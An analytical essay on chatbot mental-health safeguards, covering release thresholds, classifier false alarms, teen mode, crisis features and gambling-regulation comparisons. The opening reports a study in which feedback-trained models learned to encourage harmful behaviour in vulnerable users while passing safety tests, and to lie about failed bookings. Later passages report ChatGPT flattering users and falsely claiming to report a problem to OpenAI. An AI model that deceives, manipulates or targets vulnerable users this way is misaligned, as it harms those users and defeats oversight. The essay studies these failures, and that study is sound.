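A higher average rating can even result from harming a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence, as if talking to a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Each user's background hinted at which kind of user they were, for instance by implying that they depended too much on the chatbot.

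Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice, because that combination earned the highest average rating. Suppose that after such a change, approval of a chatbot's replies stays at 70% among ordinary users but rises from 40% to 90% among the vulnerable 2%. Average approval rises by one percentage point, and a company that looked only at the average would mistake this for an improvement.

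Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding general safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, though not reliably. In a booking task, the filtered model no longer lied that a failed booking had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking instead.

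The experiment had no real users, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Another language model wrote the users' backgrounds to order, so the clues were probably easier to spot than in real conversations. Later evidence supports part of the argument by showing that real users can approve of replies that are bad for them. User ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, and Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions. Neither finding shows that a released chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable people, but together they mean that high approval is not evidence of safety. A rise in thumbs-down ratings is still a useful warning.

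### What developers report now

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. It published the first results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI had to run the new tests retrospectively on the August version of GPT-5, which had been ChatGPT's default for seven weeks before the company replaced it.

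A commitment to run a test is weaker than a commitment to act on the result. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025 even though some test scores had fallen (*GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, 2025). It did the same with a voice model in July 2026 (*GPT-Live System Card*, 2026).

| New model | Hard test | Predecessor's failures | New model's failures | OpenAI's description |
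|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Delusions, psychosis and mania | 5.6% | 11.7% | Slight regression |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% | Slight regression |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Delusions, psychosis and mania | 53.4% | 31.6% | Improvement |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | 18.8% | 21.5% | Slight regression |
| GPT-Live-1 | Emotional reliance | 12% | 18% | Not statistically significant |

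"Slight" understates failures that doubled in one category and nearly quadrupled in another. OpenAI may still have been right to release GPT-5.1 Instant. The model did better than the August version on all of these hard tests, and early measurements in real use suggested a small improvement for mental health and a small decline for emotional reliance. But OpenAI had little confidence in either measurement because the failures were rare and its A/B tests were small.

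The voice model's result is also consistent with a real decline. If OpenAI tested each version on 200 separate conversations, the true change could be anything from an improvement of one percentage point to a worsening of 13. But in a separate test with invented prompts, failures on emotional reliance fell from 28% to 9%. OpenAI regards the two tests as complementary because the first uses real conversations, which are often more ambiguous.

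None of these three cards states a pass mark. If OpenAI had a single pass mark for psychosis and mania, it must have let GPT-5.1 Thinking fail nearly a third of the hard conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company tests the model without additional safeguards to ensure that its behaviour "meets our safety bar". The card gives no number for that bar alongside the results, but reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor on all the safety tests. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance, and reports the scores for those rules separately.

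The reporting has at least become broader. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on MentalHealthBench and on mental health tests with simulated users.

Anthropic also compares its models mainly with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on its standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5.

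Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5 despite some worse responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm. It reported that it had largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives on claude.ai. Changing the prompt is much quicker than retraining the model, but it does not protect people who use the same model through another company's app unless that company adds similar instructions. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the underlying model. A release threshold should therefore specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the product people will use, and a developer that sells both should test both.

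### Where safety frameworks draw the line

Developers set thresholds in advance for some dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for deciding whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI released it with the company's strongest safeguards so far. In this system, crossing a threshold leads to stricter safeguards but does not necessarily stop a release.

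OpenAI's framework tracks three categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also focuses on catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers protection against misuse and against models that act against their developers' intentions. Chatbot replies to people in crisis do not fit easily into any of these categories.

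The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot fault that caused ten deaths a week would pass a thousand deaths in about two years. The total could meet the definition, but no single event would. The fault would also fall outside the framework's three tracked categories. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but focused on misuse that could cause harm on a severe scale.

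European rules are similar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The most relevant here is harmful manipulation, which the code describes in terms of large populations or important decision-makers. The EU's AI Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents, including the death of one person. European law therefore addresses harm to a single user after it happens, but sets no failure rate that would prevent a release.

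### Four kinds of threshold

Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, of whom 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning. If the current model fails 2% of them, there are 30,000 failures a week. A new model reduces the failure rate by 65%, which is OpenAI's estimate for its October 2025 update in real use. That leaves a failure rate of 0.7%, or 10,500 failures a week. Whether the new model may be released depends on the kind of threshold:

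| Threshold | Example | New model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum failure rate in each stratum | No more than 1% | Passes | A strict limit can block an improvement |
| No worsening against the previous model | No more than 2% | Passes | A bad predecessor makes it easy to pass |
| Maximum expected number of cases | No more than 20,000 failures a week | Passes | The result depends on the number of users |
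| Severity-weighted total | No more total burden than before | Depends on its mild harms | Nobody can measure the weights well enough |

A maximum failure rate is the easiest rule to explain, but the developer has to decide how sure it needs to be that the model meets it. If the new model fails 7 of 1,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%, so the developer can't conclude that it meets a 1% limit. The developer would need about 6,000 conversations to have a good chance of establishing that. The limit must also suit the test. A limit of 1% may be reasonable for a representative sample of high-risk conversations but impossible to meet on a test made up of the hardest ones.

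Comparing a new model with the previous one avoids this second problem, because developers can run the same test on both. But it allows a slow decline if developers ignore small changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each update were allowed up to 10% more failures than the last, a 2% failure rate could rise to 3.2% even though every update passed. Comparing each new model with the best earlier one would prevent this.

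The third threshold should ideally limit the number of people harmed. But a failure is a bad reply, and nobody knows what proportion of bad replies make a crisis worse. If 1 in 1,000 does, 30,000 failures a week would harm 30 people, and if 1 in 10 does, they would harm 3,000. Until researchers can estimate that proportion, a developer can only limit the number of failures.

A severity-weighted total should not overrule a clear result for a severe harm, even though it looks the most complete because it can include mild harms. Suppose 1 in 500 failures causes someone to lose half a year of healthy life. The new model then prevents the loss of 19.5 healthy years a week. If it is also slightly more flattering, and each of the billion users loses more than 0.6 seconds of healthy life a week as a result, the total burden rises and the threshold blocks the release. Nobody can measure a loss of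 0.6 seconds.

For severe harms, the best rule probably combines the first two thresholds. A developer would hold back a model that did clearly worse than the best earlier one in any of a few strata chosen in advance, and would set a maximum rate for products with no predecessor. A result too uncertain to rule out a large decline should lead to more testing, not count as a pass. Diffuse mild harms also need a threshold, such as a limit on how often the model flatters users, but a small decline there could be weighed against other improvements.

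### Should the threshold tighten as the user base grows?

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI reported more than a billion in September 2026. If the failure rate had stayed at 2% and the share of users at high risk had not changed, weekly failures would have doubled from 15,000 to 30,000. A limit of 20,000 failures a week would have become impossible to meet without improving the model.

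A limit on the total number of cases seems unfair to a growing company, because each user faces the same risk as before and the benefits have grown too. If two companies merged, each with 500 million users and 15,000 failures a week, the combined company would have 30,000 failures a week and exceed the limit, even though the risk to each user hadn't changed. A strict limit could even increase harm by pushing people towards a smaller rival whose chatbot fails more often.

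The better argument for tightening is that finding and fixing a fault takes roughly the same work whether a chatbot has a million users or a billion, but the fix prevents a thousand times as many failures with a billion. The larger company should therefore test more thoroughly and fix faults that a small one could reasonably leave for later. Over time, this should lower the failure rate the larger company accepts.

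A large user base also makes a mistaken release more damaging, because everyone gets the same fault at once. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o release in two days. If a company with a billion users instead gave a new model to 1% of them for a week, about 15,000 of those people would show signs of suicidal planning. A 2% failure rate would produce 300 failures and a 2.5% rate 375. The company could detect that difference if it could recognise failures reliably. The worse model would cause 75 extra failures in that week, compared with 7,500 if everyone had it.

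### What does it cost to withhold a safer model?

When a company holds back a model, people keep using the old one. Suppose the limit in the example were 0.5% instead of 1%. The new model, at 0.7%, would fail the test, and each week of delay would cause 19,500 more failures than releasing it. If developers needed four weeks to bring the rate down to 0.5%, the delay would cause 78,000 more failures. The improved model would then prevent 3,000 more failures a week than the withheld one would have, so it would take 26 weeks to make up for the delay. By then, the company would probably have replaced it.

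In this case the company should release the 0.7% model now and keep working on the next one. A strict maximum rate makes more sense for a new feature, such as a first voice mode, because withholding it leaves people with the product they already have. Delaying the GPT-4o update would also have made sense. OpenAI already had a version in use that flattered users less, so users would have lost little while it investigated the testers' doubts.

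The decision is harder when a model improves for one group and gets worse for another. Suppose the new model has 19,500 fewer failures a week with suicidal users but fails 4% of the 700,000 users with possible psychosis or mania, up from 2%. That adds 14,000 failures. If no user is in both groups, the total still falls by 5,500, so a company that only counted failures would release the model. A rule against getting worse for any group would block the release. There would then be 5,500 more failures a week than if the model were released, but one vulnerable group would not be harmed for another's benefit.

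The company might avoid the choice by releasing the new model while still sending conversations about possible delusions to the old one. OpenAI mentions sending conversations to safer models as one possible response to problems found by measurements after a launch. The approach would work only to the extent that the company could recognise those conversations in time.

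## When should safeguards target a few users, and when should they cover everyone?

A company that cannot reliably tell which conversations to send to a safer model can make the default model safer instead. But that changes the chatbot for a billion people, most of whom were in no danger. Prevention researchers call this approach universal prevention, because it covers everyone regardless of risk. Selective prevention covers a group whose average risk is higher, such as teenagers. Indicated prevention covers individuals who already show signs of trouble, such as a user who has just described a suicide plan.

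Universal prevention is the same as Rose's population strategy, while selective and indicated prevention are forms of the high-risk strategy. A selective safeguard can act before anything has gone wrong, but most of the teenagers it covers would have been fine without it. An indicated safeguard affects far fewer people, but it can act only after someone shows warning signs, and some people never do.

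### What gambling regulators have tried

In 2006, Norway banned gambling machines from accepting banknotes. Everyone had to use coins, which slowed play a little. Kesaite and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian adolescents that found less frequent gambling and less problem gambling after the ban. A study of one change in one country can't rule out other causes, but the result fits the total consumption model, which holds that the average amount of gambling in a population and the amount of harm rise and fall together. An earlier review of 12 studies supported the model, though Kesaite and colleagues still consider the evidence thin.

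The model can be right even if only the heaviest gamblers come to harm, because when average gambling falls, the number of heavy gamblers usually falls too. A measure that covers everyone can therefore work even where the prevention paradox does not hold.

Norway's loss limits apply to everyone but affect few people. The average player of Multix, a slot-like gambling terminal, lost about 450 kroner a month, a sixth of the monthly cap of 2,700. The cap restricts only people who lose far more than average, and nobody has to identify them first. But the cap is the same regardless of income, so a poor gambler may be in serious trouble at losses well below it.

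Affordability checks are meant to take income into account. Austria's monopoly operator must run one when it suspects a customer is gambling excessively, according to Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*. At least 11 European countries have legal provisions or principles requiring operators to look out for customers in trouble, though Britain's High Court has ruled that operators there owe customers no such duty. The Dutch regulator's list of warning signs includes gambling for more than six hours in a day. Researchers have barely studied whether these measures reduce harm.

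Most online gambling operators use risk algorithms to look for these signs. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies of these algorithms and 11 commercial products, and found that most are designed to detect harm that has already happened rather than predict it. Many use totals over a period instead of the more detailed original records, and this can hide warning signs. In an evaluation of two groups of sports bettors, fewer than 1% ever crossed any risk threshold, although estimates of risky online gambling are much higher. Either the thresholds were too high or the algorithm tracked the wrong signs.

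The evidence on universal measures is no better. Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 160 articles in *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm*, but only eight were randomised trials. Most of the programmes that aimed to prevent harm before it started were lessons for school and university students. In the research they reviewed, self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask operators to bar them, had a moderate effect, but few people signed up and many of those who did broke the ban.

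### Chatbot safeguards for everyone

The most basic chatbot safeguard is to train the model to reply better. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update then cut such replies by another 65%. If both figures measure the same thing, the updated model gave poor replies about a quarter as often as GPT-4o (0.75 × 0.35).

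Better default replies also reach people whose crisis a classifier would miss. But OpenAI admits that safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might give a crisis line number when someone first mentions suicide, then give a reply that breaks its safety rules many messages later. Several of the families now suing AI companies describe long conversations like this, so default replies may be least reliable for some of the people at highest risk.

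Changing a chatbot's default behavior is also the main way to reduce mild harm spread across many users. In 2025, OpenAI said that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of answering. No classifier could identify in advance the people a bad answer would harm.

The same announcement introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI has given no figures on whether people take the breaks. It could find out by withholding the reminders from a random sample of users and comparing how long each group keeps chatting.

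### Safeguards for teenagers

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a teen mode, which adds settings, classifiers and other features to ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that people enter this mode automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. The software bases its estimate on factors such as how old the account is, the times of day it is active and the topics of conversation.

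Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The test doesn't show how often the software misses real teenagers, since an adult researcher may not use ChatGPT at the same hours or in the same ways, but users who state their age should be the easiest to identify.

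Parents can also link their account to their child's, as OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* explains. They can then turn off features such as memory and receive an alert if the system detects that the child is in acute distress. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but ChatGPT notifies the parents if they do, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

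The alerts performed badly in the same tests. Researchers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total in its title, though not every prompt necessarily warranted an alert. OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited long enough, since a link takes several hours to become active. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports the testers' reply that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

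Other parts of teen mode did better. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and the substance of its crisis responses had improved. But it failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. It also still talked like a friend. When a tester said friends were complaining about how much time the tester spent with ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other unknowns, including how quickly alerts arrive and how many parents link their accounts.

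### Safeguards for users in crisis

Routing sends messages on sensitive topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and applies to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a classifier catches 80% of high-risk messages and the safer model fails half as often, routing prevents 40% of failures.

A newer feature, Trusted Contact, involves another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

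1. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case, ideally within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but includes nothing from the chat.

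Few users may know that ChatGPT lets them nominate a contact to be alerted if they seem to be at serious risk. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked several ChatGPT users, and none had heard about the feature from the app. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and described adoption as "good" but gave no numbers. If 2% of people at serious risk have nominated a contact, and the software and reviewers together catch 80% of those cases, contacts will be alerted in only 1.6% of all cases.

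The people who choose to set up a contact may also be those who need one least. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that members of her support groups for people with suicidal thoughts had wanted a contact they could set up while thinking clearly. But these members were already talking to other people. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, thought people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts might be reluctant to name a contact, because many suicidal people believe they are a burden. Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents and her therapist, might well not have named one.

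Human review is the last step for serious cases. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it did not report self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. LAist pointed out that licensed therapists, by contrast, must intervene when a client is at immediate risk.

A safety flag helps only if someone acts on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words from the delusional episode of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that he was saving the world. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged what ChatGPT was telling Brooks. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI, it falsely said it was doing so.

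### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It defines them as systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that might include general assistants such as ChatGPT. The law combines all three levels of prevention. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human to anyone who might be misled. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind that user to take a break at least every three hours. And they must have a published procedure for referring people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

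From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the software has become better at detecting them, or because it flags more people by mistake. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It applies the three-hour rule to everyone, but companies only have to remind users that they are not talking to a human. Few people will see a reminder that appears every three hours. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day.

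Neither law sets a maximum failure rate or requires evidence that a safeguard reduces harm, so a company could comply with a safeguard that has no effect.

### Most flags are false alarms

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who really have the condition the flag is meant to detect. It depends on how common the condition is as well as on how good the classifier is:

positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

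Here *p* is the share of users who have the condition, *s* is the share of those users the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of all other users it flags by mistake.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If that share of users has one of these conditions, that is 700 people in every million. A classifier that catches 90% of them flags 630. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, it produces 9,993 false alarms, and only about 6% of the users it flags have either condition.

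| Others flagged by mistake | False alarms per million users | True cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,993 | 630 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 630 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 630 | 86% |

Catching every true case instead of 90% would raise the share of correct flags only from 6% to 7%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 of the users who aren't true cases.

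A flag for a common condition is much more reliable than a flag for a rare one. If 10% of users are under 18, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of adults, then 91% of the users it flags are under 18. This favours selective safeguards, although most of the teenagers it correctly flags are in no particular danger.

A classifier can score well on the usual measure of quality, the area under the curve, even when most of its flags are wrong. This measure combines the rates of correct and mistaken flags at every possible cut-off, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else scores at least 0.94, yet in the example 94% of its flags are wrong. Marionneau and colleagues criticise gambling researchers for relying on this measure when problem gamblers are so rare.

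One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. Suppose the company acts only on users flagged in two separate conversations, and the classifier's mistakes in the two are unrelated. Of every million users, 567 true cases and 100 others would be flagged twice, so 85% of the users flagged twice would be true cases. In practice, mistakes are often related, because someone writing a novel about a delusional detective may trigger the classifier every evening. Waiting also misses anyone who mentions a crisis only once. This may explain why, in the tests of parental alerts, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts. In 2026, OpenAI announced updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time, partly to separate rare dangerous cases from hundreds of millions of safe conversations.

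Another way is to have people check the flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of true cases and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, review would raise the positive predictive value from 39% to 91%. But with a billion weekly users, reviewers would have about 1.6 million cases a week. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about 3,400 people. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of other users, the work would take about 22,000 people. OpenAI's review team is very small and already falls behind on the disturbing messages it has to read, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Limiting review to people who have opted in, as Trusted Contact does, makes the work manageable but leaves out everyone else.

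### What a flag can justify

Whether a company should act on a flag depends on what the action does for a person who needs it and what it does to a person who doesn't. Suppose the action gives each true case a benefit *b* and imposes a cost *c* on each person flagged by mistake. It does more good than harm if

*b* / *c* > number of false alarms per true case

When 6% of flags are right, there are about 16 false alarms for each true case, so the benefit of a correct flag must be at least 16 times the harm of a false alarm for the safeguard to be worthwhile. That ratio falls to 1.6 when 39% of flags are right.

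| Response to a flag | Cost to someone flagged by mistake | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply, with a helpline number | A few unnecessary sentences | On any plausible flag |
| Routing to a safer model | A change of tone mid-conversation | On any plausible flag |
| Telling a contact the user has chosen | An awkward talk with a worried friend | After human review |
| Alerting a parent | Possible conflict at home | After human review |
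| Locking the account | Loss of work, and of someone to talk to | Almost never for self-harm |
| Calling the police | Possible violence or detention | Only for an imminent danger, if at all |

Even a correct flag doesn't predict what the person will do. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted in Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention*). A company that called the police for all hundred would therefore call them for at least 96 people who would not have died by suicide in that time. Some of those people would still benefit, since a suicidal crisis is dangerous and painful even for people who survive it. But Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be especially risky for minority groups who are more likely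 to suffer police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalised against their will.

A better classifier would not fix some responses. A chatbot that ends a conversation when someone mentions suicide may abandon that person at the worst moment, which Saltz and Leibowicz think may be a harm. If ending the conversation hurts the people the classifier correctly identifies, *b* is negative and the response is unjustified, however high the classifier's positive predictive value is. The chatbot can instead keep talking while refusing to give instructions for suicide.

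### Objections

Indicated safeguards raise a privacy problem because they rely on flags, and software has to scan everyone's messages to find the few that suggest a crisis. One former reviewer told the Pulitzer Center that the job had felt like reading people's diaries. People who expect someone to read their messages may stop confiding in the chatbot, and those with the most to hide may stop first. A company can limit the damage by leaving routine responses to software and asking permission before a person reads anything, but the software still has to analyse everyone's messages.

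Flags can also stigmatise people. Some mental health professionals question whether anyone should label a patient as high or low risk, because risk can change within a single conversation. A person labelled low-risk may act on thoughts they never mentioned, while one labelled high-risk may face unwanted treatment after they have recovered. A flag that changes only the next reply and then expires avoids most of these problems, unlike a permanent mark on an account. Universal safeguards avoid them altogether.

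The corresponding objection to universal safeguards is that they make the chatbot worse for people who were never in danger. A nurse asking about overdoses doesn't want a helpline number each time, and some people who ask whether to leave their partner do want an opinion. Each loss is small, but small losses add up across many users, just as mild harms do. If a safeguard takes one second a week from each of a billion users, it uses up about 32 years of people's time every week. A developer should therefore test a universal safeguard's effects on ordinary users as well as vulnerable ones. This is consistent with Rose's presumption that removing a harmful exposure is safer than adding something new. Training a model to flatter less removes something harmful, so it should be safer than giving everyone warnings they may not need.

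Users may also leave for a less careful product. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk for people who stay, while those who leave move to a chatbot that is three times as risky as the original. The safeguard increases total harm if more than 20% of the people at risk leave. Norwegians with a gambling problem spent heavily on foreign sites, which the loss limits did not cover, though nobody knows how much of that gambling moved abroad because of the limits. OpenAI had to explain its routing system after what Turley called "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, some of whom presumably considered leaving. Laws that apply to every company reduce this problem but can't remove it, because people can run some models on their own computers. The risk that users will leave is a good reason to prefer safeguards they hardly notice.

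The most serious objection is that companies may not want their safeguards to work. Gambling operators get most of their revenue from a small share of customers, and they also build most of the algorithms that identify customers who need help. Marionneau and colleagues found that one commercial system was advertised as using the same customer categories to prevent harm, target promotions and keep customers from leaving. Another let operators define problematic play, so they could set the threshold at a level that hardly any customers would reach.

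Gambling is an imperfect comparison for chatbots. A gambler who plays twice as much usually loses twice as much to the operator, while a chatbot subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the company more by talking more. OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention, but companies compete for active users, and those that sell advertising gain from longer sessions. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

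Outside testing is the best answer to this objection. The tests of teen mode found faults that OpenAI had not announced, and the company had to respond to them publicly. Outsiders can count the alerts that fail to reach a test account, but they can't see how many real parents received one, how many of those alerts were false, or what happened to the child. Regulators could require companies to publish those numbers, along with the thresholds they use.

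### Which level suits which harm

A universal safeguard prevents some share of all cases. A targeted one prevents a share of the cases among the people it covers, so it prevents more overall only if

share of cases in the target group × share of those prevented > share of all cases the universal safeguard prevents

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the people whose suicidal crises a chatbot would otherwise worsen, and a special response prevents half of those cases. That is 40% of the total, so a universal change would have to prevent more than 40% to do better. But suppose the harm is slightly worse judgement, and the flagged 0.15% of users suffer about 0.15% of it. Fully protecting them would prevent only that share, so a universal change that reduced the harm by 1% would do more good.

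Universal safeguards are the best choice when a harm is widespread, when the people at risk are hard to recognise, or when the fault lies in how the chatbot treats everyone. Flattery meets all three conditions. A universal safeguard should also have very few drawbacks for ordinary users. Reducing flattery would probably have few, although many of them prefer the flattering version.

Selective safeguards suit groups that a company can identify fairly reliably and whose needs differ from those of other users. Teenagers are the clearest example, since a parent can take on a role that no one has for most adults. People with a history of psychosis may need protection just as much, but a chatbot company usually doesn't know who they are and would have to intrude on their privacy to find out. It could instead let them choose a more cautious mode, but many would not, especially those who don't consider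 themselves ill. The Vanderbilt records also suggest that many cases would be first episodes, in people with no history of psychosis.

Safeguards that target users who show signs of risk are worth having when the harm is severe, the signs appear early enough to act on, and the response helps people who need it but has little effect on those who don't. Routing and crisis referrals meet these conditions better than locking accounts or calling the police. A classifier may recognise a delusion too late, after the chatbot has spent weeks confirming it.

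A company can combine safeguards for everyone with safeguards for a few users. In the earlier example, a chatbot failed 30,000 suicidal users a week, and a better default model reduced that to 10,500. If routing then caught 80% of high-risk conversations and halved the failures among them, 6,300 would be left. Routing alone would have left 18,000.
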